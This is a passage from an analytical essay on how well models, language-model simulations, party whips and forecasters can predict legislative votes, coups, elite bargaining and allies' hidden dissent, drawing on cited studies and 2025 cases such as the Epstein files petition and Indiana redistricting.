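Placing legislators on a single line works worst when parties divide internally. According to *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011), a spatial model needs 10 to 15 dimensions to fit some Houses closely, including those elected in 1956 and 1980, in which many Southern Democrats voted with Republicans.

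### Models that read the bill

Gerrish and Blei used a bill's text to estimate its position before the vote. They collected 4,447 bills and about 1.8 million votes from the US Congress between 1997 and early 2011, and used a simpler formula:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + b)))

Here *a* measures how strongly the bill divides left from right, and *b* measures how popular it is overall. One version of the model learned to estimate both numbers from words and short phrases, and another from the bill's topics.

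In their main test, Gerrish and Blei hid a sixth of the bills in each two-year Congress, trained the models on the rest and repeated this until they had tested every bill. The phrase model predicted 90% of votes correctly and the topic model 89%, while always guessing "yes" would have been right 85% of the time. But the training data could include bills from after the hidden ones. In a more realistic test, they trained the models on the first months of a Congress and predicted votes in the next three months. The phrase model got 88.1% of these votes right and the topic model 87.0%. These models got between 31,000 and 55,000 more votes right than always guessing "yes", a gain of a few percentage points.

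Kraft, Jain and Rush (2016), in *An Embedding Model for Predicting Roll-Call Votes*, represented each legislator with several numbers instead of a single position. They matched these to word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and reported higher accuracy than earlier methods.

To check whether such models still worked on later votes, Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2018), in *Party Matters*, trained several on votes from 2005 to 2012 and tested them on the next two Congresses. They left out nearly unanimous votes, which made the naive benchmark lower than in Gerrish and Blei's data.

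| Accuracy | Same years as training | 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 68% | 66% | 61% |
| Bill summary only, Kraft and colleagues' method | 81% | 78% | 70% |
| Parties of the bill's sponsors only | 81% | 82% | 67% |
| Best model with summary and sponsors | 86% | 84% | 72% |

For 2013–2014, the sponsors' parties predicted votes better than a summary of the bill did. A model combining both beat the naive benchmark by 18 percentage points in that period, but by only 11 in 2015–2016. Kornilova and colleagues link the drop to a split among House Republicans, whose conservative Freedom Caucus helped force out Speaker John Boehner. The model therefore did worst when the majority party was divided, which is when its leaders would most need a forecast. The test also left out legislators who had not served in the training years, and they are probably harder to predict.

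Similar methods give similar scores elsewhere. In *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members*, Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues (2025) used more than five million votes from Canada, Israel, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States, training their models on earlier votes and testing them on later ones. The best models predicted between 78% and 85% of individual votes, depending on the country, and the outcomes of 82% to 84% of bills. The figure for bills is hard to judge without knowing how many of them passed. If 82% did, always predicting that a bill would pass would have been about as accurate.

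### Language models in the role of legislators

In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) had a language model play each member of the US House. Its instructions included the member's biography, constituency, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. For each bill, the model considered what the member thought best and what constituents and party leaders wanted. Simulated leaders voted first, and the other simulated members saw those votes before casting their own.

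With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the system correctly predicted 91–92% of votes from later parts of the 2021–2024 period. When Li and colleagues removed the step in which leaders voted first, accuracy in one test fell from 92% to 81%. The system relied heavily on members following their leaders, which usually works but does not help predict rebellions.

The 92% may also be too high for a real forecast. GPT-4o-mini's training data ran to October 2023, so it could have included reports of many of the votes. Li and colleagues found that hiding the names of members and bills reduced accuracy by only one point, which suggests that memory wasn't the main reason for the score. But they took the members' Wikipedia pages from March 2024, after many of the votes, so the pages could still have given away some results. They compared their system only with other models, not with a simple rule such as always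 predicting "yes" or a party-line vote. Such a rule would do well on many bills like their published example, a bill for a commemorative Marine Corps coin.

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tested a model on 47 important votes from 2024, with 27,770 decisions by 710 members, and included a naive benchmark. To reduce the risk of leakage, they chose a version of Llama 3.1 whose stated training cutoff came before the first vote. They gave it each member's name, age, country, national party and European political group, as well as speeches from the debate without the speakers' names or groups.

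The model's weighted F1 score was 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting the majority vote. For each possible vote, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that vote that were right with the share of actual cases it identified, and the weighted score counts common votes more heavily. Most of the information came from party membership. For a smaller version of Llama, a member's name and national party produced almost the same score as the full description. The model also almost never predicted an abstention, although members abstained in 6% of cases. An abstention can be a cautious form of defection, and in some parliaments enough of them can defeat a bill.

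The speeches pose the same problem for planners as oral arguments do in court forecasts, because they become available only after the government has committed itself to a text. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the real speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite side, simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups often changed their votes, while centrist ones mostly didn't. An incumbent who tested different wordings on such a model might therefore learn more about how the model responds to rhetoric than about how real members would.

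More recent work has improved these methods, though mainly with small or older models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs in Predictive Political QA with Semi-Structured Data*, combined each legislator's record on similar issues with a network showing who votes with whom. On a set of US roll calls, a small Llama model scored 27 out of 100 on its own, 44 with Li and colleagues' profiles and 56 with the new method. This score, macro F1, gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, so always predicting "yes" can't score more than 50, and the best result is not far above that. Removing the network lowered the score more than removing the legislators' views on the issue, which again suggests that allegiances are more informative than the content of a bill.

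### Why accurate models can miss defectors

Most of these studies tested their predictions on later votes, but they seldom measured accuracy on defections separately. A study by Helm and colleagues is a partial exception because it tried to identify likely defectors from their Twitter posts.

| Study | Tested on later votes? | Score | Naive benchmark | Separate score for defections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
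| Gerrish and Blei | Yes, the next three months | 87–88% | 85% over the whole dataset | No |
| Kornilova and colleagues | Yes, the next two Congresses | 84% and 72% | 66% and 61% | No |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Yes | 78–85% | Not compared | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, but with possible leakage | 91–92% | Not compared | No |
| Kreutner and colleagues | Yes, after the model's stated cutoff | F1 of 0.79 | F1 of 0.67 | No |
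| Helm and colleagues | No, on other members' votes on the same bill | 87% (median) | Party line, sometimes better | Yes, for senators on four bills |

Suppose a governing party has 220 members, of whom 3% defect on a bill. A model catches 80% of the defectors and wrongly flags 5% of the loyal members. On average, it would produce these results:

| | Defectors | Loyal members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
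| Flagged | 5.3 | 10.7 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 1.3 | 202.7 | 204 |
| Total | 6.6 | 213.4 | 220 |

Two thirds of the flagged members are loyal. Loyal members far outnumber rebels, so even a low error rate among them produces many false flags. The model classifies 94.5% of the party's members correctly, while predicting that everyone will be loyal would be correct for 97%. The model is still more useful, because party leaders can talk to the 16 flagged members more easily than to all 220. But if they counted every flagged member as a lost vote, they would greatly overestimate the rebellion.

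Now suppose the opposition has 215 members, all of whom vote against the bill. The bill passes if two government members defect but fails if three do. If seven defect, it fails 213–222. A party-line forecast would predict 428 of the 435 votes correctly, or 98%, but get the outcome wrong.

Small errors in the estimated risk of defection can therefore change the forecast substantially. If each of the 220 members independently has a 0.5% chance of defecting, the chance of three or more defections is about 10%. At 1% each, it is about 38%. Even 90% overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model can distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk. Members also influence one another, so defections tend to come in groups, and a large rebellion is more likely than this calculation suggests.

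Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, tried to measure how likely each senator was to defect. They asked a language model to write posts about a bill in each member's style, drawing on that member's real posts, and measured how similar different members' simulated posts were. A senator received a high "flip score" if their simulated posts resembled those of a House member from the same party who had already defected on the bill.

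Across four bills, senators with higher flip scores defected more often, which suggests that public statements contain useful warnings. But the method needs a House vote first, and on one of the bills the Senate voted just one day later. It would also fail to flag any senator whose party had no defectors in the House. The same study also predicted votes more generally, by training a model on most members' votes on a bill and predicting the rest. This model was sometimes less accurate than assuming a party-line vote.

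Evidence from other countries also suggests that models predict party positions better than individual members' votes. Mizrahi and colleagues say their method has difficulty predicting votes against the party line. For example, it missed two Canadian Conservatives who broke with their party to support funding for museums and economic development. In the European study, simulated members dissented from their political group almost as often as real ones, but the model often misidentified the dissenters. For the centrist and centre-left groups, most of the errors concerned members who voted against the group line.

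Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, asked models to place 225 Swiss members of parliament on a left–right scale derived from their votes. GPT-5 was off by 0.75 on average. Three worked examples and information about each member's party and committees reduced the error to 0.58. Giving every member their party's average position produced an error of only 0.30, though this comparison favours the party average because the researchers calculated it from the real voting scores. Still, the best model had particular trouble with differences among the Social Democrats, and an incumbent looking for defectors needs to see such differences within a party.

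Past voting can show which legislators are hard to predict. Reutter and colleagues calculate how much each legislator's votes vary around their usual position. In their example, two Chilean deputies from the same party had similar average positions, but one voted much more erratically. An incumbent could watch the erratic deputy more closely, although the measure doesn't show which bill will provoke a defection.

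### What party whips know

Party leaders can forecast votes more directly by asking members how they plan to vote. Before an important vote, whips, the legislators responsible for party discipline, contact members and record them as supporters, opponents, undecided or leaning one way. The political scientist C. Lawrence Evans searched the private papers of dozens of former congressional leaders for these counts. Evans's book *The Whips* (2018) uses a database of nearly 1,500 counts on hundreds of bills over five decades.

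A whip count can reflect reasons that no public record contains, such as a promise to a donor or a grudge against a committee chair. Whips also learn what a doubtful member wants in return for a vote. But members may exaggerate their doubts to get concessions, or avoid answering. Leaders usually ask for a count when they are worried about a bill, so archived counts cover unusually difficult votes. Their accuracy therefore isn't directly comparable with that of a model tested on ordinary votes.

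Whips also try to change the votes they are counting. Barry Burden and Tammy Frisby (2004), in *Preferences, Partisanship, and Whip Activity in the U.S. House of Representatives*, compared 16 Democratic counts from the early 1970s with the later votes. Most members voted as they had told the whips, and those who switched mostly moved towards the leadership's position. The counts therefore underestimated the leadership's final support, partly because leaders used them to decide whom to persuade.

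In *Unbundling Polarization* (2020), Nathan Canen, Chad Kendall and Francesco Trebbi used whip counts from 1977 to 1986 to separate members' own views from party pressure. They estimated that party control accounted for about 40% of the polarisation in congressional voting, and that without it several major laws of the period would have failed or lost much of their support. An ideal-point model based only on final votes can't easily separate loyalty from conviction, so it may classify a reluctant supporter as a safe one until party pressure stops working.

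An incumbent who leads a disciplined party may therefore gain little from a statistical model. It could help check whether members are telling the whips the truth, or predict votes on minor bills that nobody has time to count. It might help opponents and lobbyists more, since they can't see the governing party's private count. Because these counts are secret, it is also hard for researchers to test whether current AI systems could predict the same votes better than good whips.

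### Votes that never take place

Roll-call data omit votes that leaders cancel because they expect to lose. In March 2017, House Speaker Paul Ryan cancelled a vote on replacing much of the Affordable Care Act because too few Republicans supported it. The House passed a revised bill 217–213 in May, so the data include that victory but not the likely defeat in March. Models of legislative votes are therefore trained mostly on bills that leaders expected to pass, much as court models are trained only on disputes that reached a judgment.

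Members of Congress introduce close to 20,000 bills in each two-year session, according to Kornilova and colleagues. The dataset contains only 382 contested bills for 2015–2016, about 2% of that number. Simulating the final vote also leaves out how a bill gets that far. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) criticizes Li and colleagues' system for this, since it forecasts individual votes but not the bargaining through which coalitions form.

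For an incumbent who acts by decree, the main question is often whether the legislature will act at all. Somebody has to propose a response, leaders have to allow a vote or lose control of the agenda, and enough members have to support it. In March 2025, House Republicans adopted a rule suspending the timetable that members could have used to force a vote on ending the emergency behind President Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. This let members avoid a direct vote on the tariffs. A forecast of how each member would vote would not have shown that leaders could prevent the vote.

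Predicting inaction can be easy, because legislatures don't act on most issues. A forecast that Congress won't overturn a particular decree will usually be correct, just as Sergeant Finley was usually correct when he forecast no tornado. It is harder to recognise the rare issue on which a few members can force a vote.

### The Epstein files

In 2025, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie and the Democrat Ro Khanna tried to make the Justice Department release its files on the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed the effort. Massie and Khanna used a discharge petition, which brings a measure to the House floor without the leadership's consent if 218 members sign it.

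All 214 Democrats eventually signed, so the petition needed four Republicans, and it got four: Massie, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Lauren Boebert and Nancy Mace. The last signature came on November 12 from Adelita Grijalva, a Democrat whom Johnson had sworn in that day, seven weeks after she won a special election. The White House tried to persuade Boebert and Mace to withdraw their names, but neither did.

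An ideal-point model would probably have predicted the wrong defectors. It predicts that Republicans near the political centre will be the first to join Democrats, but Massie, Greene and Boebert usually vote at the conservative end of their party. Their reasons for agreeing with Democrats about the files had little to do with a left–right scale.

But the signatures were public, so anyone could identify the defectors without a model. The White House knew how many votes separated it from defeat and which members to approach, but it had no way to change their minds.

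The final vote was harder to foresee, since four Republican signatures might have suggested a narrow result. On November 16 Massie said that 100 or more Republicans could vote for the bill, and that evening Trump dropped his opposition and told House Republicans to support it. Two days later the House passed the bill 427–1, with only the Republican Clay Higgins voting against it. The Senate agreed without a recorded vote, and Trump signed the bill on November 19.

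The four signatures had made a vote almost unavoidable, so Republicans could no longer help the president by keeping the issue off the floor. Publicly opposing the release would have hurt many of them politically, and Trump's reversal removed their main reason to oppose it. He probably changed position because a large defeat seemed likely, which would be a late example of Friedrich's anticipated reactions. On November 12, a forecaster would have had to predict that change as well as the members' own views.

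The vote also shows how a dataset can omit a major setback for an incumbent. Kornilova and colleagues treat a vote as unanimous if fewer than 1% of legislators oppose it. Their rule would exclude the 427–1 vote as routine, along with bills that name post offices.

### Redistricting in Indiana

In the same months, Trump pressed Republican states to redraw their congressional districts before the 2026 elections. A proposed Indiana map was meant to give Republicans all nine of the state's US House seats instead of seven. Republicans held 40 of the 50 seats in the state Senate, where a bill needed 26 votes, so the map could pass even if 14 of them voted against it.

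A party-line forecast would have predicted that the map would pass 40–10. On December 11, 2025, the Senate rejected it 31–19, with 21 Republicans joining all ten Democrats. The forecast would have been right about only 29 of the 50 senators.

Better evidence had been available for weeks. In mid-November the Republican leader of the Senate, Rodric Bray, said that there weren't enough votes for redistricting. A few days later the Senate voted 29–19 to adjourn until January, with 19 Republicans voting to adjourn. Many observers saw that vote as a test of support for redistricting, and the 29 votes to adjourn came within two of the number who later rejected the map.

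After the adjournment vote, Trump threatened to support primary challengers against Republicans who resisted. Bray agreed to bring the Senate back in December, and the state House passed the map 57–41. The pressure and the House vote were reasonable grounds for expecting enough senators to give in, but pressure can also create opponents. Senator Michael Bohacek, whose daughter has Down syndrome, announced that he would vote against the map after Trump used an insulting term for people with intellectual disabilities. No one could have learned that reason in advance from the bill's text or Bohacek's voting record.

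Early public counts were a good guide to the final vote in Indiana but not in Washington. In Indiana, 19 Republicans voted to adjourn and 21 later voted against the map. In Washington, four Republicans signed the petition and more than 200 later voted for the bill. Trump kept up the pressure in Indiana but gave way in Washington, so a forecaster had to predict Trump's actions as well as the legislators' response.

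## How well can the reactions of allies and elites be predicted?

Legislators leave long voting records, and party leaders can ask them how they intend to vote. Ministers, generals, powerful party figures, business leaders and foreign governments seldom leave comparable evidence. Most have no fixed occasion to accept or reject an incumbent's step, and they have often already acted by the time their opposition becomes public. Researchers have therefore focused on a few kinds of elite behaviour they can count, mainly coups, policy bargains and promotions.

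### Coups and other irregular removals

A coup is the most drastic way for allies to stop an incumbent, and the one with the most data. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) forecast removals that break a country's own rules for changing leaders. They found 45 such cases in up to 168 countries between March 2001 and March 2014. About 35% were classic military coups and another 38% followed mass protests, so the leader's allies started only some of them.

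Beger and colleagues built seven models, each on a different theme, and combined them. Each model separates whether a country is at risk of a leader's removal at all from when a removal might come. Slow-moving facts such as national wealth help with the first question, while protests, inflation and disputes inside the government help with the second.

They tested the combination on eight months in which a country's leader fell and 3,764 in which none did. It classified 99.2% of these months correctly, but always predicting "no removal" would have been right 99.8% of the time. A fairer measure is how well the model ranks the months by risk. Given a random month with a removal and a random month without one, it assigned the higher risk to the month with the removal 84% of the time. It still ranked an average of about 600 quiet months as riskier than a month in which a leader fell. With a cut-off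 for issuing warnings, the model flagged about a quarter of the removals, and about half of its warnings fell within six months of one.

In May 2014 Beger and colleagues delivered forecasts of the risk that leaders would be removed between April and September. The 20 highest risks add up to 1.17, or about one expected removal among those countries. Ukraine ranked first at 28% and Bosnia and Herzegovina second at 19%, but neither had a removal. Thailand ranked fifth at 6%. A court removed its prime minister the day before the forecasts came out, and the army seized power two weeks later. Thailand's risk was about six times the six-month average, but few leaders would give up a plan because of a 6% risk.

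Later coup models have also produced many false alarms. Beger and Ward's site, Predictive Heuristics, describes a test on the years 2010 to 2019, when a country had about a 1.2% chance of a coup attempt in any year. Their random forest ranked countries about as well as the 2014 model had. But averaged over the possible cut-offs, only about one warning in 20 was right, which is four times better than chance.

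CoupCast is the best-known public system for forecasting coups. Curtis Bell developed it at the non-profit One Earth Future, which handed it to the University of Central Florida in 2021. The political scientist Jonathan Powell now directs it at the University of Kentucky, where his team planned to relaunch it in spring 2025. In 2019, The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous forecast of its kind. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, however, its dataset contained only 600 positive examples, which is very few for machine learning.

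An older model, described in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, had a more impressive headline figure. It distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy, two years ahead. But if three of 160 countries are about to become unstable, a model that is right about 80% of the unstable countries and 80% of the stable ones would predict two or three of the crises and raise about 31 false alarms.

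A forecast for a whole country also can't show which step will provoke a reaction. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* gave Burundi the highest risk of a coup attempt, at 12%, so Zimbabwe's risk was no higher than that. In November 2017 Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, dismissed Vice-President Emmerson Mnangagwa, who had close ties to the army. About a week later soldiers took control of the capital, and Mugabe soon resigned. He had dismissed another vice-president, Joice Mujuru, in 2014 without provoking such a response. Coup models rely on inputs such as infant mortality and the number of mobile phones, so Mugabe could not have used them to predict that the generals would tolerate one dismissal and not the other.

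Newer AI systems also struggle to predict sudden breaks. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist (*Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*, 2026) that his team finds three public models useful once a conflict is under way. He considers all models unreliable at predicting new conflicts, partly because the data often miss what sets off a crisis.

### Forecasting a bargain

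Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, developed a method in which experts list everyone with a stake in a decision and estimate what each wants, how much influence each has and how much each cares. The method doesn't depend on a long record of similar events. An invented dispute over an emergency decree shows how the calculation starts.

| Group | Preferred length | Influence | Concern | Weight (influence × concern) |
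|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business leaders | 30 days | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |
| Army chiefs | 60 days | 80 | 0.8 | 64 |
| Party barons | 180 days | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| President | 365 days | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |

The weights add up to 214. Counting from the shortest decree, the halfway point of 107 falls among the party barons, so the initial forecast is 180 days. The full model then simulates rounds in which groups press one another to change position, until further pressure is no longer worthwhile.

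This method suits an incumbent better than a coup forecast does, because it can be rerun with a different proposal or list of players. But the result depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If the army chiefs' concern is 0.9 instead of 0.8, their weight rises to 72, the halfway point moves to 111 and the initial forecast drops to 60 days. Slightly underestimating their concern would therefore triple the predicted length of the decree.

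Bueno de Mesquita has claimed to be right 90% of the time. Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* credits him with predicting who would succeed Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and how Britain and the IRA would carry out the 1998 Good Friday Agreement. According to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, he also predicted five years ahead that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would succeed Iran's Ayatollah Khomeini, who had chosen a different successor.

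The strongest support for the figure comes from Stanley Feder, a former senior CIA analyst. He told the Hoover Institution that the agency had tested the model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and found it accurate 90% of the time. He later told Science News that he had used the model well over a thousand times, and that it had always been right when it disagreed with the experts.

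Feder's earlier account in the CIA's internal journal put the accuracy of the agency's conventional analysis at about 90% as well, so the model's 90% may partly reflect easy questions or generous scoring. The model's advantage was that its forecasts were more specific and hit the exact outcome about twice as often. That precision would matter to an incumbent choosing between 60 and 180 days.

Critics also object that outsiders can't check most of the record. Bueno de Mesquita published some forecasts in advance, but made many others for governments and companies that kept them private. The political scientist Stephen Walt has argued that outsiders therefore can't tell how many failures there were alongside the known successes. One acknowledged failure was the model's prediction that Congress would pass President Clinton's health-care plan in some form. Bueno de Mesquita blamed the legal troubles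 of Dan Rostenkowski, a powerful committee chairman whose influence then collapsed.

It is also unclear how much the simulated bargaining adds to the experts' estimates. *The European Union Decides* (2006) compared models of EU legislation, and in it Christopher Achen found that a simple weighted average of the participants' positions did at least as well as more elaborate models. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita reported that a newer version of his model beat its competitors in most tests on EU data. But EU governments state their positions in formal negotiations, so these results may not apply to a president's generals, who may have good reasons to conceal theirs.

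### Promotions in Beijing

The Chinese Communist Party publishes little about its internal politics but a lot about its officials' careers. *Machine-learning applications to authoritarian selections* (Lee, 2023) used more than 250 characteristics of 18,179 officials between 1982 and 2020 to estimate who would be promoted to the Politburo, the party's top body of about two dozen people. Lee argued that experts can tell which officials have connections to the party leader, Xi Jinping, but struggle to rank well-connected candidates against each other.

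Before the party congress of October 2022, *Machine Learning Predictions on the 20th Politburo Standing Committee* (Lee, 2022) identified Li Xi, Li Qiang, Chen Min'er and Cai Qi as strong contenders for the top leadership. All but Chen joined the seven-member Standing Committee, making up three of its four new members.

Predictions for the wider Politburo were less accurate. In *AI has spoken*, Lee named five men for seats that usually go to male civilians from the Han majority. Only Chen Jining, whom the model had ranked 12th, got a seat. Hu Heping, whom it had ranked first, did not. Well-known allies of Xi were evidently easier to predict than the officials just below them.

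Human analysts did reasonably well without machine learning. SinoInsider's *How We Fared* (2022), a consultancy's review of its own forecasts, claimed correct predictions for five of the seven Standing Committee members and 16 of the 24 Politburo members. The scored list was called "Version 1" of one scenario, which suggests that the firm had published others, and picking the best of several lists afterwards would overstate the firm's accuracy. Eleven of the 24 had also sat in the previous Politburo, so a forecaster could get many names right by predicting little change.

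Past rules could mislead a forecaster too. *20th Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party* describes an informal convention that leaders aged 68 or over don't serve another term. But Xi stayed on at 69 and kept the general Zhang Youxia, who was 72.

These forecasts help outsiders guess whom a ruler will promote, which the ruler already knows. Xi would need to know how the people he promotes will behave later, and he has misjudged this at least once. Xi brought General He Weidong into the Politburo in 2022, and the party expelled the general three years later.

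### Chatbots in the role of foreign leaders

An incumbent who depends on foreign partners could ask a simulated president or prime minister how the real one would respond. The CIA has built a tool for this. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), the agency's analysts already write profiles of foreign leaders from public information and spies' reports, and can also talk to virtual versions of them. Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* noted that the agency wanted the public to know about the project. The agency has not published evidence of how often the virtual leaders respond as the real ones do.

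Role-playing a conflict may help predict how the parties will react. Kesten Green (2005) gave several groups descriptions of eight real conflicts, with the names disguised. Students who acted out the conflicts with one another reached the real outcome 62% of the time, while game theorists who only read the descriptions did little better than chance. In a later study, Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting it out. These participants predicted about 32% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 28% expected from guessing.

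These results suggest that interaction matters more than imagining a character. A chatbot that answers an analyst's questions may therefore be less useful than several simulated leaders bargaining with one another. The chatbot may also repeat a leader's public statements when the leader would privately accept much more, or much less, than they imply. For example, a foreign government may condemn an emergency decree without intending to cut off aid.

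### General AI forecasters

AI systems that forecast all kinds of events have improved quickly. They search for news, estimate base rates and combine the forecasts of several language models. In 2026 they caught up with the best human forecasters on the standard tests.

A year earlier, experts still beat the best of the 12 models that Lu (2025) tested in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, using 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. That model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 (lower is better) and did particularly well on politics. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. It projected that AI would match them around late 2026, and AI did so a few months sooner.

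| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Metaculus, team of bots against professional forecasters | Bots behind by 20.0 points |
| October 2025 | ForecastBench, Brier score | Best AI 0.101, superforecasters 0.081 |
| January to May 2026 | Metaculus, team of bots against professional forecasters | Bots behind by 1.25 points, too little to rule out chance |
| July 2026 | ForecastBench | Several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters |
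| September 2026 | Metaculus Cup | AI first, second and fifth |

For the 2026 match, Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten leading bots and compared them with those of ten professionals on 99 questions. Nine of the professionals individually beat every bot. In September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Neither an incumbent nor the incumbent's opponents would therefore need a large intelligence agency to get forecasts of this standard.

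The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on human forecasts from 2024, which the researchers adjusted statistically for comparison with newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that these superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticism of the baseline is fair. Good Judgment also cited professional forecasters' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

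The more important objection for political planning is that the systems may be copying market prices. On some ForecastBench questions they see the current prediction-market price, and one earlier model's forecasts had followed those prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the prices they had received, and that none clearly did better. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so copying those can't explain the bots' success there. Still, no market will offer a price on whether the defence minister would resign over a decree that is still secret.

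AI forecasters have an advantage in searching public evidence. A forecaster who works with Preseen wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the company's system read election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for clues about the Pope's travel. A similar system could read every speech, company filing and provincial newspaper for signs that an ally is losing patience. Governments have started to buy such services. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government.

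AI's ability to predict the effect of a political step is less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked models how likely one event would be if another happened. The models did much worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts believed that AI had since improved but still trailed the best humans on such questions. Even a correct answer may not isolate the effect of the incumbent's choice. The institute is therefore running experiments in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows, which they cannot do with a real cabinet.

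### Allies who hide their views

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. He developed the idea in *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, and in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People who privately opposed the communist governments had attended official rallies and repeated slogans. Each saw the others doing the same and underestimated how many shared their views.

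In Kuran's account, someone who dislikes the government compares the discomfort of pretending to support it with the penalty for speaking out, which shrinks as more people speak. Suppose pretending causes a minister 3 units of discomfort, and the penalty for speaking out is 10 units, minus one for each colleague who has already spoken. The minister will speak once seven others have. If a scandal raises that discomfort to 5, five others are enough. In both cases the minister praises the president until then, so no one can see that the risk has grown.

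The ruler is worst placed to know what ministers think. A minister may confide in a spouse or an old friend, but has most to fear from the ruler, who can end a career or order an arrest. Advisers who report on other people's loyalty have the same incentive to please. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, because the power to punish disloyalty also makes it harder to detect. An incumbent who gains power step by step may therefore become less able to predict how elites will react to the next step.

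Public opinion surveys show that such concealment can be large. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. Using this method in China, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that 50% to 70% of people supported the Communist Party, compared with over 90% when asked directly. In Russia in 2015, however, Timothy Frye and colleagues found about 80% support for President Putin, within ten points of the result from direct questioning. The amount of concealment therefore varies a lot, and these surveys covered ordinary citizens, who have less to lose from speaking openly than ministers do.

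Speeches, votes and newspaper interviews show how allies behave while they hide their real views. A forecasting model trained on these records is often good enough, because most allies keep hiding their views, but most of its errors will come when allies stop.

Eddie Yang tested a related problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using AI that decides which Chinese social media posts to censor. Such AI learns from examples of critical posts, but censorship removes many of them, and fear leads people to disguise their criticism or not write it at all. Yang found that the AI became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. Its accuracy fell most in crises, when people spoke more openly and their posts no longer resembled the training data. More data of the same kind didn't easily solve the problem, but data from freer societies helped.

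Yang studied posts by ordinary people, so applying the result to a ruler's inner circle is an extrapolation. The problem is probably worse there. Millions of people post online, but a cabinet has perhaps 20 members, and no comparable group in a freer country can supply the missing examples of what they would say if they felt safe.

### Small differences and opposite reactions

Even an incumbent who knew every ally's private opinion could fail to predict how the allies would react. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. This differs from an institution's response threshold, which is the size or kind of step that prompts it to respond.

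Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, and those two are enough to bring in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the riot ends with one participant instead of 100. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1 anymore, and the two people with a threshold of 2 won't join until there is one more rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so the two crowds would look almost identical in a survey. A newspaper would probably describe the first as a radical mob and the second as peaceful citizens with a single troublemaker.

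Real thresholds don't form such a neat chain, and in a group with several people at each level, losing one person wouldn't stop the rest from acting. But Granovetter found sudden jumps in less artificial cases too. Suppose the thresholds in a large crowd follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the crowd. If their standard deviation is 12 percentage points, about 4% of people end up acting. If it is 13, almost everybody does. A forecaster who knew the average exactly but slightly misjudged how much people differed would get the outcome badly wrong.

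The five ministers in an earlier example, each waiting for two colleagues to resign, are a small version of the same model. With so few people, a single error can matter even more. Some groups are still easy to predict. If every general would wait for at least ten others and no outside event moves them, it is safe to forecast that nothing will happen. The hardest groups to predict are those in which a few people are prepared to go first and others would quickly follow, and these are the groups about which a nervous incumbent most needs a reliable forecast.

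### What surveillance and private data could add

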